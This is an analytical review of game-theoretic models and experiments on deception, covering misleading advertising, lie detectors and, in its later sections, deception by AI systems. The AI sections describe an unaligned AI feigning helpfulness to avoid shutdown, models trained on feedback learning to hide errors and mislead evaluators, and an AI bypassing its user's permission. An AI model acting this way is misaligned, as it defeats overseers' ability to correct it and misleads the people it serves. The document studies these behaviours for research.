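In both of these models, buyers know how often firms lie, and their distrust keeps prices down. If buyers instead believe what they hear, false claims push prices up. Glaeser and Ujhelyi (2009) study this case in *Regulating Misinformation*, with misleading health claims as their main example.

Suppose the true benefit people get from a product is spread evenly from $12 down to below zero, with ten people for each dollar. Two firms make the product at no cost, and each chooses how much to sell. False advertising makes everyone overestimate the benefit by the same amount. The model gives the following results, excluding the cost of advertising.

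| Exaggeration | Price | Number who buy | Buyers' true gain | Profits | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $4 | 80 | $320 | $320 | $640 |
| $3 | $5 | 100 | $200 | $500 | $700 |
| $6 | $6 | 120 | $0 | $720 | $720 |
| $9 | $7 | 140 | −$280 | $980 | $700 |

When the firms are honest, they restrict supply to keep the price up, so 40 people who would benefit from the product don't buy it. A small exaggeration leads some of them to buy. As the exaggeration grows, total welfare rises until all 120 people who benefit are buying, then falls as people start to buy a product that harms them.

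But buyers lose from the start, because they pay more and some buy a product worth less to them than its price. Glaeser and Ujhelyi show that misinformation always reduces the gains of consumers who receive none of the profits, and that it can benefit consumers overall only if they own shares in the firms. Deception may therefore be good for society as a whole in this case while harming its targets.

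The advertising also uses resources. In 1900, the president of a patent medicine trade association said that the industry spent between a third and a half of its revenue on advertising. In the example, a $3 exaggeration adds only $60 to the total, so a campaign costing more than $60 would leave society worse off too.

Glaeser and Ujhelyi find that if all advertising is misinformation, the best policy is to tax it or limit its quantity. Government advertisements that contradict the firms' claims work less well, because the firms respond by spending more on their own advertising. The case for combining policies is stronger when firms can also improve their products, because in this model misinformation raises demand, which makes those improvements more profitable.

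### Honest reports with the same outcome

A rule can eliminate every false statement without making the target better or worse off. A woman selling a house asks two buyers what it is worth to them and promises to sell to whoever names the higher figure, at that price. Each buyer's true value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only he knows it. In equilibrium, each buyer names half his true value. The buyer with the higher value gets the house, and the seller receives about $33,000 on average.

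She then hires an agent who asks the buyers for their true values, promises to halve them, and sells to the higher bidder at the halved figure. Now neither buyer has any reason to lie. A buyer who values the house at $80,000 could tell the agent $60,000, but that would have the same effect as bidding $30,000 in the original sale, where he preferred to bid $40,000. Both buyers tell the truth, the same buyer gets the house as before, and the seller still receives about $33,000.

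This is an instance of the *revelation principle*, which Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and other theorists developed in the 1970s. For any equilibrium, including one in which people lie, a mediator can ask everybody for the truth, work out what each of them would have said and done in that equilibrium, and carry out the same outcome. Someone who lied to the mediator would only get the result of imitating a person with different information, which he could have done in the original equilibrium but chose not to do.

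The principle also applies to advice. The biased adviser could tell a computer the exact state, and the computer could send her client only a recommendation to invest 0.15 or 0.65. She would report truthfully, he would follow the recommendation, and he would lose as much as when she advised him directly.

The mediator has to keep to the rule of halving the values buyers report. If it passed their true values on to the seller and she then demanded the full amount, the buyers would go back to understating them. In the original sale, buyers can protect themselves by understating their values, and the mediator's halving gives them the same protection. Truthful reports alone therefore don't earn the seller more. To get more, she would have to change what buyers gain or lose by each report, for example by setting a minimum price.

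### Penalties for deception

A penalty changes the sender's incentives, and Sobel notes that a large one can help the target by letting the target force the sender to reveal everything. In the product market where 30% of products are good, a penalty that stopped sellers from ever calling a bad product good would raise the informed buyer's average payoff from 0.16, when 80% of sellers are honest, to 0.30.

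But Sobel adds that this depends on which equilibrium occurs. If all sellers say the same thing and the buyer ignores them, his beliefs don't change, so he isn't deceived and no penalty applies. The buyer then gets 0, which is less than he got in the partly honest market. For example, a firm that fears large fines might replace specific claims with empty slogans. Sobel also notes that restrictions can harm both sides when disclosure is costly, because they may drive firms out of business. A small firm with a good product could close because it can't afford the tests needed to back up its claims.

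*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) makes the sender's deception cost depend on how far she moves the target's beliefs. If Alice tells Bob at midday that it is midnight, he doesn't believe her, so she bears no deception cost. Eilat and Neeman measure deception against the message the target expects from a sender in her position, whereas Sobel would compare her message with those that bring the target closer to the truth.

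In one example, a proposal is good with probability ⅓, and the sender always wants the target to accept it. The target gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If the sender loses nothing by deceiving, the target ignores the sender and rejects every proposal, which is correct ⅔ of the time.

Now suppose she loses an amount equal to the change in his probability. If he expects honesty, a false "good" moves his probability from 0 to 1, so she loses 1, which cancels what she gains from his acceptance. She can therefore be honest in equilibrium, and he always decides correctly.

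If the cost is unlimited, she can do better for herself, like the seller who could commit to a reporting rule. She says "good" about every good proposal and half of the bad ones, and the target is again right only ⅔ of the time, the same as without a signal.

The unlimited cost makes her follow the reporting rule he expects, but that rule can still favour her. She never deceives him by Eilat and Neeman's definition, because she sends the messages she is supposed to send, but a false "good" is still deceptive by Sobel's. A regulator who only holds firms to their announced standards would face the same problem if firms could choose standards that let them label half of the bad products "good".

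### Imperfect lie detectors

The target can try to detect lies instead of penalizing them. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes raises an alarm after a deceptive message and, less often, after an honest one. The target sees the message and whether there was an alarm, then guesses the state. The sender always wants the target to guess wrong.

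The main application is a computer network. The defender, who is the sender, runs decoys called *honeypots* alongside the real systems. She can make a decoy look busy or a real system look idle. The attacker, who is the target, tries to attack only the real systems.

A better detector can help the defender, as in this invented example. Of 100 systems, 90 are real and 10 are decoys. If the attacker attacks a real system, it gains 2 and the defender loses 4. If it attacks a decoy, it loses 3 and the defender gains 1.

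- With a detector that catches 50% of deceptions and falsely flags 30% of honest signals, the attacker ignores the alarms and attacks everything. His total payoff is 150 and the defender's is −350.
- With one that catches 95% and falsely flags 10%, he takes the alarms seriously. In equilibrium he attacks about 81 real systems and 1 decoy. His payoff rises to 160 and the defender's to about −325.

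The better detector exposes most of the defender's decoys, but it also makes the attacker more cautious around the real systems, which matter more to the defender. The defender doesn't always gain from a better detector, however. In Pawlick and colleagues' numerical example, she does best with the most accurate detector when 10% of systems are decoys, but with the least accurate one when 40% are. In their numerical experiments, the attacker, who is the target of the deception, never did worse with a more accurate detector, though they leave the proof to future work.

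A detector's balance between missed lies and false alarms also affects how often senders tell the truth. Suppose the two states are equally likely and matter equally to the target. If the detector catches 90% of lies and falsely flags 30% of true messages, 75% of messages are true in equilibrium. If it catches 70% of lies and falsely flags 10% of true messages, only 25% of messages are true. But the target guesses the state correctly 75% of the time with either detector, because he knows which one he has and interprets the messages accordingly.

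## Does game theory show that deceptive AI strategies are contrary to human interests?

Game theory shows this only under fairly strict conditions. If an AI system can affect a person only by influencing their decision, and the person decides as well as possible, then no strategy serves that person better than telling them the truth. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) proves a version of this. But AI systems also act on the world directly, people don't always decide well, and people other than the one deceived often have something at stake.

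### The shutdown game

In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with its human overseer's preferences, and only the AI knows which. The AI first chooses whether to help people. The overseer sees this choice, then leaves the AI running or shuts it down. He gets a payoff of 1 for leaving an aligned AI running or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 for either mistake.

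The AI gets 1 for acting according to its type, which means helping if it is aligned and not helping if it is unaligned. It gets −1 for acting against its type. It also gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if the overseer shuts it down.

If the AI always acts according to its type, the overseer's best reply is to shut down every AI that doesn't help, which earns him 1 every time. But an unaligned AI then gets 1 − 10 = −9, when it could get −1 + 10 = 9 by helping, so honesty is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues study, both types help and the overseer leaves them all running.

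| What the AI does | What the overseer does | Overseer's average | Aligned AI | Unaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts according to its type | Shuts down unaligned AIs | 1 | 11 | −9 |
| Always helps | Leaves every AI running | 0 | 11 | 9 |

Without any signal, the overseer would also average 0, because he would be right half the time whatever he did. The deception therefore lowers his average payoff by 1 compared with the truth benchmark, but does not lower it compared with having no signal.

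### An incentive to deceive

Ward and colleagues define deception without referring to anyone's beliefs or intentions, because people dispute whether AI systems have either. Their definition has three steps, each based on what the target does in equilibrium.

1. The AI has an *incentive to influence* the overseer if he would behave differently in response to some strategy that is worse for the AI. Here, if the AI acted according to its type, he would shut down half of all AIs instead of none.
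2. It has an *incentive to signal* its type if it would have no incentive to influence him once he could see the type for himself. In this game he would then ignore whether the AI helped.
3. It has an *incentive to deceive* him if, in addition, he behaves differently from how he would if he could see the type. In equilibrium, he leaves unaligned AIs running that he would otherwise shut down.

This definition of "incentive" is broader than the usual one, since the AI needn't gain anything by misleading the target. In another of their examples, an AI predicts whether a diamond is in a vault. It gets a payoff of 1 for giving the location in incomprehensibly precise coordinates, and nothing for saying plainly whether the diamond is there. The human operator can't read the coordinates, so he guesses and is right half the time instead of always. The AI has an incentive to deceive him under this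 definition, even though it gains nothing from his confusion.

### Why truth is best for the target

An AI's strategy is *truthful* about a state if a target who responds as well as he can always acts as though he had seen the state himself. Theorem 2 in the paper concerns two-player games in which the AI affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. In these games, the target gets his highest possible payoff when the AI is truthful.

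The proof starts by holding the AI's strategy fixed and letting the target see the state as well as the signal. Good's theorem on free information implies that this can't lower his average payoff, so his average payoff when he sees both is an upper bound on what he can get from the signal alone. If the AI is truthful, the target acts as though he had seen the state, so he reaches that bound.

The theorem also needs the ceiling to be the same for every strategy the AI might use, a step that Ward and colleagues leave implicit. Once the target sees the state, the AI's action can't change what each of his decisions is worth. With s for the state, a for his decision and U for his payoff,

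average payoff under any strategy ≤ E[maxₐ U(a, s)] = average payoff under a truthful strategy

In the shutdown game, the best decision earns 1 whichever type the AI is, so the ceiling is 1.

### What the theorem needs

As printed, the theorem's condition is about probabilities. Once we know the target's decision, learning what the AI did must tell us nothing more about his payoff. This condition fails in the shutdown game itself. Suppose the AI acts according to its type and a careless overseer leaves every AI running. If we know only his decision, his payoff is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If we then learn that the AI didn't help, we know that it is unaligned and his payoff is −1.

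In this case, the AI's behaviour reveals the overseer's payoff but doesn't cause it. The condition has to be causal, meaning that the overseer's payoff would stay the same if we changed what the AI did but held its type and his decision fixed. The shutdown game meets this condition, and Ward and colleagues probably intended it, since they justify using the theorem by noting that the AI's action affects the overseer's payoff only through his decision.

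The state also has to include everything relevant to the target's decision that the AI could tell him. Suppose a coding assistant knows whether a program is slow and whether it deletes the user's files. It could truthfully report only the program's speed, or only whether it deletes files. The first report is truthful, but the second may serve the user much better.

The paper concludes that deception lowers the target's utility, but its theorem proves only that deception can't raise it above what truth would give him. The paper's definition closes most of this gap, because under it an AI has an incentive to deceive only if the target's behaviour differs from every best response he could make if he knew the state. That behaviour must earn him less than truth would, since otherwise it would be one of those best responses.

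The target does lose, but this follows almost directly from how the framework defines deception. A false statement that the target sees through doesn't count as deception. An AI that always exaggerated by a known amount would count as truthful, like the referees whose readers discount their praise. The theorem is therefore about successful deception that changes decisions, and we can't infer from it how often an AI's false statements have that effect.

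### An overseer who doesn't respond well

The theorem assumes that the overseer makes the best use of what he sees. Suppose only 40% of AIs are aligned. Without seeing their behaviour, he would shut them all down and average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If he takes helpful behaviour as proof of alignment, every unaligned AI behaves helpfully and he leaves all the AIs running. He then averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than if he had not watched them.

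An informed overseer avoids this loss. In equilibrium, two-thirds of unaligned AIs help and the rest don't, so a helpful AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. The overseer leaves one in ten helpful AIs running. An unaligned AI that helps then gets −1 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −9, the same as it gets by not helping. The overseer's average payoff is 0.2.

Because an AI might be deceiving him, he shuts down nine out of ten of the aligned AIs he would have wanted to keep, even though he understands the situation perfectly. The same can happen at even odds if leaving an unaligned AI running is worse than shutting down an aligned one, as most people who worry about such systems would say.

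### A truthful AI may not be on offer

The theorem compares deception with truth, but an unaligned AI in the shutdown game would lose 18 by being truthful. If the only alternative is an AI that gives no signal, an informed overseer would gain nothing by switching.

The truth benchmark is more useful to a designer who can change the AI's payoffs. An unaligned AI loses 2 by helping, because it gets −1 for acting against its type instead of 1 for acting according to it, but it gains 20 by staying on instead of being shut down. If it got less than 1 for staying on and lost equally little when shut down, staying on would gain it less than 2, and it would no longer pretend to be aligned. Honesty would then be an equilibrium, and the overseer's average payoff would be 1.

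### When the AI's actions matter in themselves

In the shutdown game, the overseer gets nothing from the AI's help. Suppose instead that he gains 3 whenever it helps. With an honest AI, he then averages 2.5, made up of 1 from correct decisions and 1.5 from the help, since only aligned AIs provide it. With an AI that always helps, he averages 3, all from the help, because his decisions average 0. Deception now leaves him 0.5 better off, because an unaligned AI has to be useful to avoid detection.

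This benefit lasts only as long as the pretence, and the example assumes that a wrong decision still lowers his payoff by just 1. If an unaligned AI later did serious damage, the 3 would do little to make up for it. Either way, the theorem no longer determines whether the deception harms him, because the AI now affects his payoff directly.

The direct effects of an AI's actions can also make its deception look more harmful than it is. An AI that steals from a user's bank account harms him even if it admits the theft. A false account statement that hides the theft does additional harm only if he could have done something about it, such as recovering the money or preventing another theft. To judge the deception, we have to set aside the direct harm and ask what the user would have done if he had known.

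### The target, the user and third parties

Ward and colleagues also describe a nuclear command system in which an AI can give a human commander an intelligence report on whether another country is about to attack, or withhold it. The commander gets 1 for launching when an attack is coming or holding back when none is, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 1 if he doesn't launch and −1 if he does.

If the probability of an attack is 0.3, a commander without the report holds back and averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the report, he would always be right and average 1, but he would launch 30% of the time, so the AI withholds it. If the probability of an attack is 0.7, a commander without the report always launches. The AI then reveals the report, because doing so reduces launches from 100% of cases to 70%. In both cases the AI aims to prevent launches, and it is truthful only when the truth makes a launch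 less likely.

At a probability of 0.3, the AI's deception lowers the commander's average payoff by 0.6. But the deception may help people who would suffer from a launch, and it may hurt people whom a launch would have protected. The model has no payoffs for any of these people, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether the deception is good or bad for humanity as a whole.

The AI in this example hasn't read the report. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a definition based on honesty would exclude the case, because an honest AI only has to report accurately what it has observed. They warn that honesty is a weaker safeguard, since a system could meet some definitions of it while manipulating its own beliefs.

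We also need to distinguish the target from the AI's *user*, the person it works for. Suppose an AI agent is selling a man's bicycle. He would accept as little as $100, the buyer would pay up to $200, and honest bargaining would lead to a price of $150. The agent falsely claims to have another offer of $180, and the buyer pays that. The buyer loses $30 and the user gains $30. If the claim instead makes the buyer walk away, each loses the $50 they would have gained from an honest sale. So bluffing benefits the user on average only if fewer than three in eight buyers walk away.

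The user, the target and third parties can have quite different interests in the same deception.

| Deception | Target | User or owner | Third parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unaligned AI passes for an aligned one | The overseer loses | Often the same person | May suffer from what the AI does later |
| An agent invents a rival offer | The buyer loses | Gains if the sale goes through | Mostly unaffected |
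| An AI withholds a report from a commander | The commander loses | The commander | May gain or lose |
| Decoys mislead someone attacking a network | The attacker loses | The network's owner gains | The owner's customers gain |

Theorem 2 covers only the "target" column, so it supports a claim about human interests in general only when the target's interests represent everyone's or when the others lose too. The interests of an overseer trying to keep the public safe come close to representing everyone's, but those of a buyer haggling over a bicycle don't.

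### A definition based on belief and intention

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a narrower definition that is closer to philosophical usage. An AI deceives a target about a proposition if the AI intends to cause the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the AI doesn't believe it.

They still define belief and intention by behaviour. A party believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false. A party intends an effect if the effect was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been certain. By this standard, the AI that gives coordinates for the diamond doesn't deceive the operator, because his guess doesn't affect its choice.

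Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The army gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

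In one equilibrium, the army always defends and the opponent attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army gets 2 by bluffing, compared with 1 if it retreated and was attacked. The opponent averages 0.9, the same as without a signal and 0.1 less than with a truthful one. The difference arises because the army is weak one time in ten, and the opponent then gets 0 instead of 1.

Ward and colleagues don't include harm in this definition, so deception can help the target. Suppose the surveyor from the earlier example finds water in the farmer's field and ticks "inconclusive" to stop him from drilling for oil. He grazes sheep, as he would if he knew the field was empty, but he would have drilled if he had known only that it wasn't empty. By the 2023 definition, he therefore believes the field is empty, and she has deceived him. He gets 1 from grazing, whereas he would have lost 10 by drilling.

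The 2022 definition compares his decision with the one he would make if he saw the whole state. He would then sink a well and get 3, so by that comparison he has lost 2. The same deception can therefore count as harmful to its target in one paper but not in the other, depending on whether the comparison is with knowing the whole truth or only with having one false belief corrected.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

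So far the AI has had goals of its own. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows how an AI can learn to deceive people when its developers are trying to train it to do what those people want. The paper studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common training method in which human evaluators compare examples of the AI's behaviour and choose the ones they prefer. Training estimates how much the evaluators value each kind of behaviour and adjusts the AI to score as highly as possible on that estimate.

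The problem arises when evaluators see only part of what the AI does. Suppose an AI is asked to install software, and an attempt succeeds half the time. The user's payoff is 4 if the attempt succeeds, −2 if it fails and he sees the error message, and −3 if it fails and the AI hides the message, because he then has to find the problem himself. If the AI doesn't try, his payoff is 0.

The evaluator sees only a log, which is empty if the AI hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks only 10% of empty logs come from hidden failures, she values an empty log at −0.3.

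| What the AI does | True average value | How good it looks to the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.3 |

Training therefore favours an AI that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the AI raises its score by making evaluators overestimate it more. The user gets 0.5 less than from an AI that shows its errors, but 0.5 more than from one that doesn't try.

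If the evaluator knew that the AI always hid errors, she would value an empty log at −3 and would not overrate the AI's strategy. In this example, she prefers an AI that shows its errors if she suspects a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time. Lang and colleagues prove that a strategy looks only as good as it is when the evaluator knows the AI's exact strategy and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

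Evaluators can also be too suspicious. Suppose another installation produces no message when it succeeds, and the evaluator takes silence to mean that the AI skipped the job. The AI may then learn to print long reports that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The reports give the evaluator more accurate information, but reading them leaves her worse off overall. Ward and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the target can see the truth without any loss of utility.

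The main theorem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* says that if this kind of training prefers an inferior AI to the best one, the inferior AI must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The reasoning is short. Averaged over everything an AI does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The AI that training prefers has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best AI. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so it must cause more overestimation than the best AI, less underestimation, or both.

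Training that accounts for what evaluators can't see may work better than ordinary training. In three of four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this correction produced the best behaviour. In the fourth, even a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs left it unclear what she wanted. A successful installation looked the same to her whether or not the AI had switched off error messages, so no one could tell from her choices how much she valued each outcome.

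### When the AI and the human want the same thing

In *assistance games*, the AI and the human have no conflict of interest because they receive the same payoff, but at first only the human knows what she values. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that honesty is always best for the sender in one such game. But the sender is the human, not the AI, and she is telling the AI about her preferences. She has no reason to mislead an AI that will use whatever it learns to serve her.

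Their result is about the human's honesty, so it doesn't show that an AI would be honest with her. They also mention an exception in which she sometimes makes random errors in her choices, so a misleading message may occasionally give her a better outcome. They expect honesty to be best if she and the AI interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to future work.

Sobel's result on common interests applies to an AI's messages, so in equilibrium none of them harms the human. The AI may still have good reasons to hide things, and Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) find three in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

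The first is that hiding some information may be the only way to convey more important information. In an example based on theirs, five versions of a program are available, but only two work with the rest of the user's software. The AI knows which two, but it can communicate only by removing versions from the list she sees. If it shows her all five and she picks at random, she has a 40% chance of choosing one that works. If it removes the three that don't work, she always chooses one that does.

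A user who assumes the short list is complete wrongly thinks the other versions are unavailable, but she gets what she needs. A user who knows how the AI edits the list learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, if we judge the AI's whole strategy in this way, the user and the AI can always achieve their best result without the AI withholding information. The AI also doesn't need to edit the list if it can tell the user which versions work.

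The second reason is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor. Getting the brand she prefers is worth 1 to her. Later, the AI will choose between two types of computer for her, and the right type will be worth 10. If the AI labels the computers truthfully now, she gets 1, but the AI has to guess the type later, so she averages 6 in total. If it falsely labels them as different types, her choice reveals which type she prefers. She gets the right brand only half the time, but the AI later chooses the right type, so she averages 10.5 in total.

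This is deceptive, and it leaves her 4.5 better off. The theorem on truth doesn't apply, because her payoff also depends on what the AI does later. But if the AI could ask her which type she prefers, she would get 11, minus the effort of answering. She would rather answer if that effort lowered her payoff by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues show that the AI no longer needs to interfere with what the human sees if the two can communicate freely in both directions. They add that in practice communication takes effort and can fail.

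The third reason is human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. In the standard model of error that Emmons and colleagues use, people make fewer mistakes when they think more is at stake. If the difference between the options is d, they choose correctly with probability

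eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ)

After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, so she chooses correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. After reading the manual, she chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. Withholding the detail helps her by less than 2%, and only because it makes her take more care than is warranted when the difference is small.

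An AI that shares a person's interests may also act without letting her decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) found that an AI has a reason to keep its off switch working if it is uncertain about what the human wants and treats her choices as evidence. Unlike the AI in the shutdown game, the AI in this model has no separate interest in staying on. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't.

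In their example, an AI has code for deleting some of a user's files. The code is equally likely to suit an old or a new operating system. Only the AI knows which system the code suits, and only the user knows which one she has.

| User's system | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code yields a payoff of 0. If the AI always asks for permission without saying which code it has, the user agrees only when she has the new system, and their average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI then bypasses the user in half of all cases, even though their payoffs are identical. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2.

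## What has been measured when AI systems deceive people?

Many experiments on deception by AI systems record only how often the systems deceive. To measure how the deception affects people, researchers also need to compare the outcome of each person's choice with a benchmark, such as the outcome if the system had told the truth or said nothing.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compares 18 language models in simple games with cheap talk. It measures how often a model announces one action and takes another, but not what the other player would lose by believing the announcement. The definition of deception in the survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes the AI system's possible benefit but not the target's loss.

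### Advisers that overstate

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight language models also played the biased adviser, who knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the client to invest slightly more than that number. The study collected 39,569 messages.

In equilibrium, the adviser conveys only rough ranges. The models instead reported the number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

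The client that received these messages was a statistical procedure, not a person. It estimated from the messages how far the models overstated and recovered the true number almost exactly, so the exaggeration hardly harmed the client and gained the adviser nothing.

A credulous client would invest exactly what the adviser wants. With a bias of 0.12, he would invest 0.12 too much each time and lose 0.0144, which is worse than if he were told the truth. In equilibrium, the adviser would tell him only which of two ranges the number was in, and he would lose 0.035 on average. With no adviser, he would lose 0.083. So even a client who believed these models would do better than theory predicts for one who sees through a strategic adviser.

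The models might not always be so easy to decode. When the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium has, those designed to reason at length before answering named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. Some models can therefore be strategically vague when given this hint, though they weren't without it.

### Training for approval

Lang and colleagues (2024) showed in theory how training on people's feedback can favour an AI that hides its failures. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported experimental results consistent with this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Feedback training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve its wrong answers. The rate of these mistakes rose by 24.1% for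 a question-answering task and 18.3% for programming.

The experiment compared the trained model with the same model before the training, not with truthful answers or no answers. Nobody gained, since developers who train a model this way want correct answers, not errors that are harder to spot. The evaluators' mistakes had no further consequences in the experiment, so it didn't measure how much they would have harmed someone who used the answers.

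Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured consequences as well. They trained two versions of a small language model to advise customers in a virtual shop, with another language model as the evaluator. For one version, the evaluator rated each conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, the evaluator first saw a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it met his needs. Showing the outcome removes a reason to mislead, because a false claim can make a customer expect a good purchase but can't add a missing feature to the product.

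The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the highest score was 1. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

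| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Those who used the first one then scored −0.16 on average, although they could have scored 0 by walking away. An informed customer can't average below 0, so at face value the result means people believed the chatbot too readily.

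But individual scores varied widely. With about 100 people per chatbot, −0.16 is less than two standard errors below zero, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that these customers would have been better off buying nothing. The difference of 0.59 between the two chatbots is much better established. The participants were also shopping for features the researchers had chosen, and they might be more careful when buying for themselves.

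Hardly anyone gained from the deception. A developer who cared only about immediate ratings would have scored 3.74 instead of 3.69. A real shop might have sold more, but many buyers would have wanted to return their purchases.

### What the customer can still learn

A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of shop to compare a chatbot's claims before and after training on immediate satisfaction. When the model had been told that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

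After the training, the model's claims were less closely tied to its beliefs, so the problem wasn't simply that its beliefs had become less accurate. The researchers estimated those beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. They measured the change with a *Bullshit Index*, which is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. A model whose claims were always true and one whose claims were always false would both score near 0. This makes the index useful for judging harm to an informed target, because he could learn the truth from either of them but almost nothing from a model that scores near 1. The training raised the index by about 0.29.

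The product market with 30% good products illustrates how such a change could affect buyers. Suppose the assistant knows the quality, makes false claims at the measured rates, and, like the model, calls a good product good 87.5% of the time before training and 97.8% afterwards. A buyer who buys whenever it praises a product would average 0.3 × 0.875 − 0.7 × 0.118 = 0.18 before training and 0.3 × 0.978 − 0.7 × 0.679 = −0.18 afterwards. He would average 0.30 if the assistant always told the truth. An informed buyer would stop buying after training and get 0. Feedback training would therefore leave the credulous buyer worse off than if the assistant said nothing, and make the assistant useless to an informed buyer.

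The paper also estimates which kinds of misleading language are associated with bad decisions, using the same score from −1 to 1. Decisions scored 0.89 lower after training when the assistant had misled the customer with true statements (paltering), compared with 0.49 lower before training. Decisions also scored 0.53 lower after training when the assistant had made claims without evidence. Flowery language made no significant difference, which fits the view that customers can see through puffery.

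These associations do not prove causation. An assistant has more reason to palter about a product with a serious drawback, and the customer might have scored badly with that product anyway. The scores come from evaluators' decisions, and the researchers used language models as evaluators when they trained the chatbots. The 200-person study is therefore better evidence of what people lose.

### Training to win sales and votes

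A company could train its model on sales instead of ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated the audiences, and the two models learned from the messages these audiences preferred.

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that the two figures come from different training methods. After training with the method that produced the 14% rise, Llama won 55.9% of its contests against its untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more in every thousand.

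One training method raised the share of Qwen's pitches that contained misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the pitches won hardly any more contests than before. On social media, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%). An increase of three false pitches per thousand can't explain most of that preference, so people must mainly have liked something else about the descriptions. A seller might gain from the training, but nobody bought anything in this experiment. It measured how often the models made false claims and how attractive their pitches were, but not what buyers lost.

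### Paid to find the right answer

A quiz measures harm more clearly, because each question has a right answer and researchers can pay people for finding it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, and others chatted with an adviser, which was either a person or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and changed some of the questions.

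| Adviser | Correct answers with truthful advice | With deceptive advice | Average of the two | With no adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% | 75.3% |

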